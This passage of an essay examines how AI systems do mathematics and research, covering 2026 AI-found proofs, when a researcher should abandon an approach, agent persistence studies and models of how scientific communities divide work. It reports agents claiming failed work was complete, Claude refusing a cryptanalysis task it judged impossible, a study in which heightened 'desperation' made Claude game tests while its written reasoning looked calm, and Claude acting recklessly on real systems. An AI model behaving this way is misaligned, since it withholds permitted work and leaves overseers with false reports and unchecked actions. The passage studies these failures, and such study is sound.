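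Two other results went against expectations. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that certain formulas for moving points around in space can always be run backwards. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a Claude model found a formula that meets the conjecture's condition but sends three different points to the same place. The unitary synthesis problem is whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if it could consult a suitable source of ordinary yes-or-no answers. Scott Aaronson, who posed the problem with Greg Kuperberg, expected the answer to be no. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes that OpenAI's positive answer is the opposite of what most researchers thought.

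Overturning a false consensus can't explain the other results. Aaronson writes that nobody seriously doubted L = BPL, which means that random choices add no power to computers with very little memory, yet a whole community of researchers had failed to prove it. Many experts did doubt the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. But the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz never did, so a human researcher with the right expectation had already been working towards a proof for years.

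Unusual taste may still have contributed to the proof of Unique Games. The proof relies on a new code, which Moshkovitz described to Aaronson as "some alien craziness". She thinks there may also be a proof that uses a more natural code. People who look for natural constructions first may take longer to find an ugly one that works. The new code also suggests that AI can do more than refute conjectures and apply known techniques from one field to another, which is how Schneier on Security summed up its achievements in August.

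Another widely held belief, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two quantities calculated from a table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly because its minus signs allow shortcuts. Mathematicians had conjectured since the 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another the same day.

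The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Bernhard Riemann calling it "very probable" in 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. The proof ran to 17 million lines of computer code, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. By his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His expectations about where to look seem to have helped.

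Half of the results in the table went against expectations or against what people had tried to prove. This doesn't mean experts are wrong half the time, because famous results are not a random sample, and surprising ones attract more attention. Open problems aren't a random sample of conjectures either. Suppose experts believe 100 conjectures, of which 90 are true. They work mainly on proofs, and they prove 45 of the true ones and refute one of the false ones. About 17 per cent of the 54 conjectures still open are false, compared with 10 per cent of the original 100.

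A machine that tried both directions would then overturn expert opinion more often than the experts' general record would suggest. Its advantage would come from searching where people hadn't looked, and would shrink as the neglected answers ran out. Freedom from expectations probably helped in this way with the unit distance conjecture and perhaps with 3-SAT, but it can hardly explain proofs of statements that people already believed and had spent decades trying to prove.

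### Why mathematics may be a special case

Unlikely ideas are safer to pursue in mathematics than in most fields, because proofs can be checked. Many of the 2026 results came with a version in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step. The computer scientist Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that people must still make sure the formal statement is the one they meant. Once they have, even a thousand failed attempts need not lead anyone to accept a false theorem.

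Few other sciences can filter out false results as reliably as mathematics. Suppose a medical researcher tests 1,000 unlikely treatments, of which ten work. If each trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a treatment that works and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the researcher will find eight good treatments and about 50 useless ones that look good, so only 14 per cent of the apparent successes will be real. Expert opinion about which treatments are plausible would help reduce these false alarms. A machine that ignored expert opinion could do well in mathematics and badly in medicine, even with the same intelligence and patience.

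Having no reputation to lose can also be a weakness where checking is poor. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that language models fill gaps in long proofs with plausible text because, unlike a human colleague, they don't risk their reputation by being wrong. Their training is probably a more direct cause, but the comparison with a human colleague is fair. A proof checker catches such a gap at once, but in history or ecology a reader might take years to notice one. An author who feared embarrassment would have had a reason to look for it first.

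*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When answers can be checked, developers can reward right ones automatically, as DeepSeek did, and discard failures later. Both are harder when experts disagree about what counts as a good answer. *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) argued that the October results might be a step towards general intelligence or might depend on methods that work only where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI had disclosed too little about its procedure for outsiders to tell which.

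Even within mathematics, AI systems were mostly answering questions that people had chosen. In July, Buzzard called them "abysmal" at asking their own questions, which he said were boring, obviously true or obviously false. Gowers had guessed in May that AI would soon become good at asking interesting questions and building theories. A proof checker is little help in training a model to do this, because it can confirm that a theorem is true but not whether it is worth knowing.

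## When should a researcher who never tires give up?

An AI system that can attempt thousands of problems still has to decide how long to spend on each one and when to try a different approach. People often move on when repeated failures discourage them, which wastes good ideas if it happens too soon. But failures are evidence that an approach may not work, and a researcher who ignored them could do worse than one who got discouraged at about the right time.

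### Switching after two failed weeks

Suppose a mathematician can attack a problem with geometry or with algebra. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the geometric approach is workable. If it is, each week of work on it has a 20 per cent chance of producing a proof. The algebraic approach is certainly workable, but each week of work on it has only an 8 per cent chance of producing a proof. She should start with geometry, because its chance of success in the first week is half of 20 per cent, or 10 per cent.

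To see how long she should stay with it, imagine 100 mathematicians in her position. Geometry is workable for 50 of them, and 10 of those find a proof in the first week. Of the 90 who fail, 40 have a workable approach, so after one failed week the chance that hers is workable is 44 per cent. Her chance of finding a proof in the second week is a fifth of that, or 8.9 per cent, and geometry is still the better choice. Another 8 mathematicians find a proof that week, which leaves 82, of whom 32 have a workable approach. Her chance for the third week is therefore 7.8 per cent, and she should switch to algebra.

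| Failed weeks | Chance that geometry is workable | Chance of success next week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 39% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% |

If she switches after two weeks, she needs about 12.2 weeks on average to find a proof. Starting with algebra would take 12.5 weeks, so giving up on geometry too early costs her very little. Working on geometry for 20 weeks before switching would take 18.8. If she never switched, half the time she would never find a proof. (Quitting early is cheap here only because algebra is nearly as good. With a worse alternative, it would cost more.)

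A mathematician who gradually lost enthusiasm for geometry over those two weeks would make the same choice without doing the calculation. But feelings also respond to things that have nothing to do with geometry, such as a bad night's sleep or a rejected grant. A machine could rely on the calculation instead of a feeling, but it needs one or the other because, as Simon argued, a mind with several goals needs some mechanism to end work on each of them.

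### Cheap time and many copies

If a machine did a week's work in an hour, it should still switch after two failures, because it would speed up both approaches equally. But its mistakes would waste much less time. Staying with geometry for 20 rounds would waste less than seven hours.

The cost of work matters more when there is no better approach to switch to. Suppose geometry is the only approach, a proof is worth $100,000, and a week of the mathematician's time costs $5,000. Another week is worth paying for as long as its chance of success is above 5 per cent, so she should give up after five failures. A machine that did the same work for $50 should continue until the chance fell below 0.05 per cent, which takes 27 failures. Making the work a hundred times cheaper therefore justifies continuing through about five times as many failures. Both would be right to stop when they did, but the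 machine would sometimes succeed with an idea that a person had sensibly dropped, as may have happened with the unit distance conjecture.

Actual prices vary a lot. OpenAI put the cost of each of the ten mathematical results it announced in August at less than $2,000, according to Willison (2026). Someone who valued such a result at $1 million could reasonably spend $2,000 on any problem with a better than one in 500 chance of being solved. But computing time is never completely free, since the same chips could be used for something else.

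With many copies, the decision about when to switch becomes one about how to divide the copies between approaches. If ten copies all spend the first week on geometry, and their attempts are independent, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one finds a proof. If they all fail, the chance that geometry is workable drops to 10 per cent, as it would after one mathematician had failed for ten weeks. The best division is two copies on geometry and eight on algebra, which gives a 58 per cent chance of success in the first week. The lone mathematician should likewise spend two weeks on geometry.

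Independence is a strong assumption, however. If all ten copies make the same attempt, ten failures provide no more evidence than one.

### A nose for progress

Every failed week in the example looks the same, but real failures differ, and a good researcher can often tell a near miss from a waste of time. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) calls this skill a "nose" and suggests that large language models (LLMs) don't yet have it to the degree that people do.

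Adding partial results to the example shows how much it helps to be able to tell which ones are promising. Suppose a failed week produces an encouraging partial result 60 per cent of the time if geometry is workable, but only 20 per cent if it isn't. After one failed week with an encouraging result, the chance of success next week is 14.1 per cent, and the mathematician should stay with geometry. Without one, it is 5.7 per cent, and she should switch at once. Someone who found every partial result equally encouraging would learn nothing from them and would still put the chance at 8.9 per cent.

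Gowers describes this last problem in his conversations with ChatGPT. It would often tell him that it hadn't answered his question but had reduced it to a narrower and more precise one. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress.

He was trying to explain why almost all of the most famous results by language models had been examples or counterexamples. Models know a great deal and work fast, so he guessed that they do best when the right method is to try many ideas until one happens to work. Some ways of looking for an example work like this, such as going through a stock of standard ones or choosing one at random. Others require judgement. A mathematician may make a guess, work out why it failed and use what she learned to make a better one, but this helps only if she can tell whether her guesses are improving.

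Gowers gives two reasons why models might not learn which approaches are worth trying just by getting bigger. First, they learn from published mathematics, which consists of "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers". These proofs omit the dead ends, so a model can't learn from the literature how to recognize one early. Second, a system that can try nearly everything gains little from learning what to leave out.

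Trying every sequence of moves stops working when proofs get long. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten plausible moves. An eight-step proof is one of 100 million sequences, which a fast machine might get through. A mathematician who could rule out seven of the ten moves at every step, without ever discarding the right one, would have only 6,561 to consider. For a 16-step proof, the machine faces 10 million billion sequences and the mathematician about 43 million. Making the machine a million times faster would let it search proofs only six steps longer in the same time.

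The autumn results have made part of this argument out of date. Most of OpenAI's October results weren't counterexamples, and AI systems have since proved major theorems such as the Unique Games Conjecture. The October results took an average of only about three hours of thinking each. Unless the steps were mostly familiar, it is hard to see how a system could find long proofs in that time without ignoring nearly all the available moves. So the best models must have some sense of which moves are worth trying. Gowers had expected them to improve quickly, and warned that his essay might soon be interesting mainly as a record of how things stood in early August.

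His point about published proofs also seems weaker than it first appears. He says that mathematicians learn to do research largely by doing it, but many models now learn that way too. DeepSeek's model, for example, learned from practice alone to abandon unpromising solutions. But it trained on short problems, and the skill may not carry over to a project that lasts months.

The point about incentives has held up better. A model that succeeds on 9 per cent of its attempts, as OpenAI's did in October, may still be following many dead ends that a person would have avoided. Gowers said he would be convinced by a proof like the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which concerns patterns in high-dimensional grids. The method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly took it up. He also wants such a proof to seem natural in hindsight. The Unique Games proof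 was surprising, but the strange code at its centre hardly seems natural.

Gowers suggests that developers could penalise a model during training for exploring too many dead ends. But if the penalty for failed weeks were large enough, the mathematician in the example would learn never to try geometry, or never to start at all.

### Are AI systems tireless?

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about 50 years old. The conjecture was that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, one can choose a collection of closed loops so that every link belongs to exactly two of them. The model doesn't get tired, but OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* still told it to work for at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up".

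Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in the necessary effort (*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). The model was to assume that a proof existed, and up to 64 agents could work at once. People also wrote a stopping rule into the prompt, which the model had only to apply. When an approach came to depend on an unproved statement as hard as the conjecture itself, the model was to mark it as blocked and return to it only if an agent proposed a new mechanism. This rule deals with the habit Gowers complained about, of treating a reduction to an equally hard question as progress.

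According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model finished in one hour. The eight-hour minimum may still have helped by discouraging the model from quitting in the first ten minutes, but nobody has published a comparison without the minimum.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a similar case. Researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attack against a weakened version of a standard cipher. At first the model wouldn't work on the problem because it considered improvement impossible. A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think such problems can't be solved, and that they need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the instructions for its own agents, telling them to look for new ideas. When Claude later proposed switching to a different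 cipher, the researcher told it to stay with this one. It found the main idea after about three more days.

The model stopped at first because it had put the chance of success so low that even the first week of work seemed pointless. Fatigue wasn't the cause, since a few sentences of encouragement got the model working and rest would not have. Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that models underestimate their abilities because they learned what is possible from texts written before they could do such things. He gives the example of an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, which declined to list the 1,023 moves that solve a ten-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, saying this was impossible to do by hand. Goedecke expects the problem to fade as reports of AI discoveries enter the training data. That seems likely, although a model that had read only about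 successes might overestimate its chances.

In another of Anthropic's projects, two copies of the model investigated the same idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work. A second copy can therefore prevent an idea from being abandoned too early, unless both copies make the same mistake.

### Stopping early and reporting success

The best measurements of how agents stop come from programming, because hidden tests can show whether the work was finished. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine leading models 69 long projects, divided into 574 steps. Each step was a substantial request, such as updating a program to a new version of a programming language. The agent had two to four hours for each one.

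The agents seldom ran out of time. Only 12 per cent of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the models the typical failed step used about a quarter to a third of the time allowed. Zeng and colleagues examined a sample of final reports to find out why the agents had stopped. In 52 per cent of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26 per cent, it named failing tests or missing features and stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left. The agent gave the time limit as a reason in only 3 per cent.

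These agents mostly stopped because they wrongly thought the work was finished. Many had tested it only against their own reading of the instructions, so their tests repeated their misunderstandings. Successful agents were more likely to check against something independent, such as an official set of tests. More time alone might not have helped the agents that failed. When the same model passed a step on some attempts and failed it on others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long.

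*Reveree* (2026) tested more directly whether persistence would help. It gave agents puzzles in which they had to work out how a compiled program functions. One agent, Codex, gave up with budget left in 98 per cent of its failures. Telling it not to give up turned 10 to 15 per cent of those failures into successes. That is a useful gain from one instruction, but in most cases Codex would still have failed, after using more of its budget.

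Other agents carry on for too long. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models working on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles and software repairs. It then replayed each recording to the same model and asked at every turn how much more work the task would need, or whether it had become impossible. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. They usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping a run as soon as the model called the task impossible saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the computing in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Losing four in a hundred routine repairs may be acceptable, but few people would give up a 4 per cent chance of proving an important theorem to save computing.

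Some agents get stuck. In a test of phone-operating agents, *iOSWorld* (2026) found that 60 of one model's 119 failures in one setting involved repeating the same action at least three times in a row. A bored person would have tried another button, but the agent had neither boredom nor any other mechanism to make it stop repeating itself.

A model's internal activity may already contain the information needed to decide when to stop. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple detectors on this activity, the numbers that a model computes as it works. The detectors could predict from the first round of a task whether the agent would eventually fail, well before its visible behaviour showed this. Ruan and colleagues used them to halt runs that were likely to fail, setting the threshold so that about 90 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded could continue.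 The detectors serve the same function as discouragement in a human researcher, but they are added from outside, and their designers can choose how many good runs they are willing to lose. However, the detectors were trained on past tasks with known outcomes, and a new research problem may not resemble any of them.

### Giving up and clinging on in research

Research agents can make both mistakes in the same project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each, and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The papers' authors then judged the results and firmly rejected both. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. After that, neither changed its basic approach, even though none of the dozens of automated reviews recommended acceptance.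 The agents responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half the money unspent.

These runs used Claude Opus 4.8, with one project repeated on GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models may do better. But earlier studies described the same pattern. *ResearchGym* (2026) reported that agents tended to keep patching the first approach that ran instead of trying alternatives. *InnovatorBench* (2025) described an agent that stopped a training run to look for a faster method, although the run needed about ten hours and the agent had about 21 hours left. The paper called this impatience. An agent with no experience of waiting can still act impatiently if its training never rewarded it for letting a slow job finish.

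In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried to correct these habits with rules. They put six agents in a simulated research community and gave them questions from recent papers, without the findings. Without rules, agents tended to drift towards easier questions and justify them as important. So Du and Chung made each agent commit to a direction for a fixed period, and had a supervising agent refuse nearly all requests to change it. Each agent also had to stop at regular intervals and consider whether its direction was still worth pursuing.

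On a question about how a game-playing program makes plans, the agents rediscovered 75.8 per cent of the original findings with both rules and 57.9 per cent with neither. Du and Chung removed both rules together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Combining them makes sense, though, because a commitment prevents a researcher from abandoning a question after one bad day, and a scheduled review prevents the commitment from lasting for years. Human institutions use grants and thesis committees in much the same way.

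Even with these rules, the agents showed poor judgement, putting considerable effort into questions that human researchers would find uninteresting.

### Emotion concepts under pressure

Repeated failure can discourage a student into abandoning an experiment, but it can also make them desperate enough to invent the data. Researchers at Anthropic have found something in a language model that affects its behaviour much as desperation affects a person's.

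Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories about characters feeling each emotion. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which gave them a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They could then measure how strongly a pattern appeared while the model did other work, or strengthen it artificially to see what changed.

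In one experiment, researchers gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, such as adding up lists of numbers faster than any correct program could. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger after each failure. It peaked when the model considered a trick that worked only because the test lists all shared a special property. The pattern faded once the trick passed the tests.

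Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less, so the patterns influence behaviour. When the researchers strengthened desperation, the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical while it cheated. A supervisor looking for signs of panic in the text would have missed the cheating in those cases.

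None of this shows that the model felt desperate, a point Anthropic also makes. The experiments measured activity and behaviour, which can't settle what the model felt. Unlike a human mood, the patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, including a fictional character's, rather than a lasting state of the model. The experiments covered one model, which newer models have since surpassed, and the tasks were designed to be impossible.

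They do show that a machine without fatigue or ambition can still respond badly to failure. The mathematician needed a signal that rose with each failed attempt so that she would know when to try algebra. In Claude, such a signal made a fake solution more likely, when Claude should have reported that the task couldn't be done. The model probably learned this from human writing, in which desperate people often cut corners. Anthropic suggests that developers could train models not to connect failing tests with desperation. That would be safer than removing the response to failure altogether, which might produce an agent that pressed the same button for ever.

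Refusing to stop can also do harm outside the research. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude models had pursued their tasks recklessly in several security tests and had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were acting on real systems, not in a simulation.

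## Would a community of detached researchers do better science?

If all researchers abandon an approach at the same time, nobody is left to work on it, even if each of them chose a sensible time to stop. Philosophers of science have long argued that ambition and stubbornness help prevent this, because they keep some people working on ideas that the evidence doesn't yet favour. If they are right, a community of detached researchers might do worse science than flawed ones, even if each detached researcher reasoned better.

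### Ten researchers and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence favours the phlogiston theory, an old account of burning, by 51 to 49. At noon Antoine Lavoisier does an experiment that shifts the balance to 51 to 49 in favour of his own theory. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all work on phlogiston in the morning and all switch to Lavoisier's theory as soon as they heard the result. Someone in charge of chemistry would have wanted people working on both theories all along, since the evidence was so evenly balanced.

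An example with numbers shows what uniformity can cost. Suppose ten researchers want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If n of them use method A, its chance of success is:

0.6 × (1 − 0.5^n)

Method B works or fails independently of A, and its chance of success with n researchers is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^n). Someone working alone has a 30 per cent chance with A and a 15 per cent chance with B, so A is the better choice. A's chance can never exceed 60 per cent, however many researchers use it, because it may be the wrong method for this molecule. Each extra researcher on A adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

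| Using A | Using B | Chance that at least one method succeeds | Each A user's chance of a prize | Each B user's chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 6.0% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 65.9% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 68.8% | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 70.2% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 70.6% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 70.3% | 11.6% | 5.8% |

If all ten researchers follow the best evidence, they all choose A, and the group succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. If seven choose A and three choose B, the chance is about 70 per cent. The group can therefore lose ten percentage points even when every researcher is right that A is better.

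Ambition can solve the problem, as the last two columns show. Suppose each method that succeeds earns one prize, and everyone who used it is equally likely to win. When all ten researchers use A, each has a 6 per cent chance of a prize, while the first to move to B would have a 15 per cent chance. Moving improves a researcher's chance until three people are using B. A fourth who moved would cut their own chance from 8.5 to 7 per cent. Researchers who care only about prizes therefore settle with seven using A and three using B, though none of them is trying to help the group.

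Kitcher reached a similar result, assuming for simpler algebra that the two methods can't both succeed. But ambition doesn't always help. If a method has little chance of success until several people are using it, the first person to switch gains nothing, so everyone stays with their current method. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory head who can order a whole team to switch may then help the community.

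Stubbornness can also keep people working on the less promising method. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show rigorously that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and it later proved correct. Kitcher thinks that geology was better off for their persistence, even if it was irrational. He takes a similar view of Joseph Priestley, who defended the mistaken phlogiston theory long after nearly everyone else had given it up. It makes sense to treat the two cases alike, because a community can't know in advance which of its stubborn members will turn out to be right. Stubbornness also has a drawback, since an established scientist's presence can keep newcomers with other ideas out of a field.

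### When a group agrees too soon

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how good each method is, but real researchers learn this mainly by using the method. A group that drops a good method too early may therefore never discover its mistake.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrates this with stomach ulcers. In the nineteenth century, some scientists suspected that bacteria caused them. In 1954 a prominent specialist examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers then concentrated on stomach acid. The specialist had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren first saw it in 1979, and in 2005 Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for discovering that it is the main cause of ulcers.

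In Zollman's 2010 model, a small group of simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two methods. Both succeed about half the time, but one has a success rate 0.1 percentage points higher. The scientists start with weak, randomly chosen opinions. Each round, every scientist makes 1,000 attempts with whichever method they currently think is better, then uses Bayes's law to update their opinions on their own results and those of the colleagues in their network. One round provides very little evidence, because chance typically moves a success rate over 1,000 attempts by about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the real difference. As a result, the worse method looks better almost half the time.

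Zollman compared a network in which every scientist sees all the results with a ring in which each sees only those of two neighbours. The ring was slower, but it settled on the better method more often. When everyone sees the same misleading results by chance, they can all drop the better method at once, and then nobody produces the results that would correct them. In the ring, misleading results reach only a few scientists at a time, and the others keep testing the better method.

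Strong initial opinions had a similar effect to the ring, because the scientists took longer to change their minds. But when Zollman combined the two, groups often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. He concluded that communities need transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested a wider range of settings and found that the ring helps only when the problem is very hard. The worse method's success rate was 50 per cent. With ten scientists, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 scientists and the original tiny difference between the methods, the fully connected group chose correctly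 in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Hiding results from scientists therefore seems a poor general policy. Rosenstock and colleagues note that it would be odd to share less data just when data are scarce. They would rather require more evidence before anyone rejects a theory, or have some people keep testing the unpopular one. In every model they discussed, the community still needed transient diversity.

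King expects thousands of AI scientists to work together on single problems. A group that large could be expected to nearly always succeed only if its members' errors were independent, and copies of one system may make the same errors.

### Can confirmation bias help a group?

Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, added confirmation bias to a version of the model in which everyone sees all the results. Their scientists sometimes ignore a colleague's results, and do so more often when the results surprise them:

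Chance of accepting a result = λ^t

Here λ is how likely the scientist thought that result was, and t sets the strength of the bias. If λ is 0.1, a scientist with t = 0 always accepts the result, one with t = 0.25 accepts it 56 per cent of the time, and one with t = 0.5 does so 32 per cent of the time. Scientists always accept their own results.

Groups with more of this bias settled on the better method more often. Scientists who favoured the better method didn't abandon it after a few bad results from other people, so the group went on testing both. But the bias also slowed agreement. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased groups still hadn't after 30,000.

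A stronger form of the bias did harm. Gabriel and O'Connor had earlier modelled scientists who rejected outright any result that seemed too unlikely. Groups then often split into permanent camps, and when the scientists were strict enough, fewer of them reached the right answer.

The helpful bias applies to any surprising result, including one that is surprisingly good for the favoured method, so it is milder than that of a chemist who blames every failed run on a dirty flask. Gabriel and O'Connor found much the same benefit when scientists were biased only against data that supported the rival method. Nobody in the model hides or destroys data, so a result that one scientist ignores can still persuade another.

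Zollman has also found that biased scientists can outperform unbiased ones in a simple model, but warns that small changes in the social structure of such communities can take them "from being excellent to being abysmal".

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber go further and argue that confirmation bias may have evolved because it helps groups to reason. When two people disagree, each looks for the best arguments for their own position. Neither has to research both sides, and the group can then compare the arguments. Peters, a philosopher of science, draws on such research to argue that a scientist's commitment to a conclusion can make a group more reliable even while it distorts that scientist's own thinking.

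This arrangement resembles a trial, in which lawyers argue for opposite sides and a jury hears both. It fails if everyone starts on the same side, because they will all collect arguments for that side. It also requires people to judge other people's arguments more fairly than their own. The evolutionary claim is hard to test, but the benefit to groups doesn't depend on it.

Lawyers don't have to believe their clients, however. A group needs someone to make the case for each side, and an AI agent can do that on request, as the agents with assigned views on immigration did. A community using such agents would still need others with no assigned side to judge between them.

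### Assigning approaches on purpose

An artificial community might therefore get the benefits of stubbornness without any stubborn members. A coordinator could tell six agents to use method A and four to use method B, while all ten still believed, correctly, that A was better. Human scientists also divide their work, but *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes their coordination as "neither planned nor explicit".

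Kitcher considered whether people could believe one theory while working on another. He thought this made sense for someone who cared more about the community finding the truth than about finding it personally, and called it a "bloodless ideal" of rationality. Few people live up to it, but it might suit an artificial mind very well.

Assigning agents to methods would work quickly in Zollman's model. If five agents always used one method and five the other, their pooled results would identify the better method with 95 per cent reliability after about 270 rounds. The group couldn't get stuck on the worse method, because it would keep testing both. Half of the attempts would use the worse method, however, which could matter if each attempt meant treating a patient. The coordinator could end the assignment once the evidence was good enough, but would find it harder to get a stubborn scientist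 to switch methods.

Agents could also sometimes try the method they think is worse. Rosenstock and colleagues examined a related model in which agents do this. When agents experimented in this way 5 per cent of the time, the ring did better than the fully connected group. At 35 per cent, the fully connected group did better, so agents that explore enough don't need to limit how widely they share results.

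People can plan for diversity too. In *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, Wu and O'Connor compare several ways of producing it and prefer other methods to encouraging stubbornness. For example, a central funder could pay for work on several theories and leave scientists free to believe whatever the evidence supports. An artificial community's main advantage would be speed, since its members could change direction overnight without losing years of training.

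A coordinator still has to judge roughly how promising each approach is. Small errors may not matter much. If method B had at best a 1 per cent chance of success instead of 30 per cent, it would still be worth assigning one of the ten researchers to it, because the tenth person on A adds so little. But a coordinator that gave B no chance, or never thought of it, would assign nobody to it.

Stubborn people provide some protection against a coordinator's mistakes because they don't wait for permission. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, when most specialists had dismissed the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. But a dissenter can pursue an idea for decades without anyone else learning from it. Lykoudis couldn't publish his results, and the authorities eventually fined him.

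### How much do AI systems differ?

A coordinator needs different ideas to assign, and current models may not supply them. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* reports a test of 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and OpenAI. Each model read 102 papers in materials science and biology and proposed ten new hypotheses to extend each paper.

Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model. For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.64 between companies and 0.72 within one model, on a scale where 1 means the same. Ten hypotheses from one model had about as much variety as 2.9 completely different ones. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6. In biology, it rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

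Hypotheses about the same paper are bound to have something in common, and ten biologists who had just read it might also suggest similar next steps. The test didn't compare the models with people, although people's predictions varied much more than models' in Li and colleagues' survey. Nobody assigned the 12 models different approaches, so the result can't show how well that would work. It does suggest that using models from several companies isn't enough to produce varied hypotheses.

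*Agentic AI Scientists* attributes some of this similarity to training on human ratings, which favours answers that most raters find familiar. It suggests that developers could instead train models to reproduce the full range of experts' opinions. It also proposes a public database in which AI scientists would have to register each hypothesis before testing it. Developers could then reward new models for suggesting hypotheses that differ from the registered ones. They would also have to reward quality, since most unregistered ideas are bad.

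*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes markets in which AI agents and people would trade laboratory time, money and other scarce resources, partly to avoid duplicated work and keep projects diverse. If everyone who used a successful method had to share the reward, agents, like the prize-seekers in the example, would have a reason to try neglected methods. But they would crowd into the same methods if the market paid them for agreeing with the majority. These proposals are plausible but have no track record yet in working science.

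Human scientists who use AI may already be concentrating on the same topics. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues found that AI users published more papers while the range of topics studied shrank. According to the University of Chicago's *New Research Shows How AI Tools Are Expanding Individual Capabilities*, AI users also received nearly five times as many citations as other scientists and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier, but AI adoption was associated with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

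This evidence is about people using AI tools, so it shows little directly about artificial researchers. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025, and most of that period predates modern language models. AI tools also work best on topics with plentiful data, and ambitious scientists might have moved to those topics anyway.

The finding still counts against the idea that ambition spreads scientists out. Kitcher's prize-seekers avoid crowded methods because they would share the prize with more people. Citations can have the opposite effect, since a busy topic has more authors who might cite each paper. Ambition can therefore spread scientists out or draw them together, depending on what their community rewards.

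### Agents that copy their teammates

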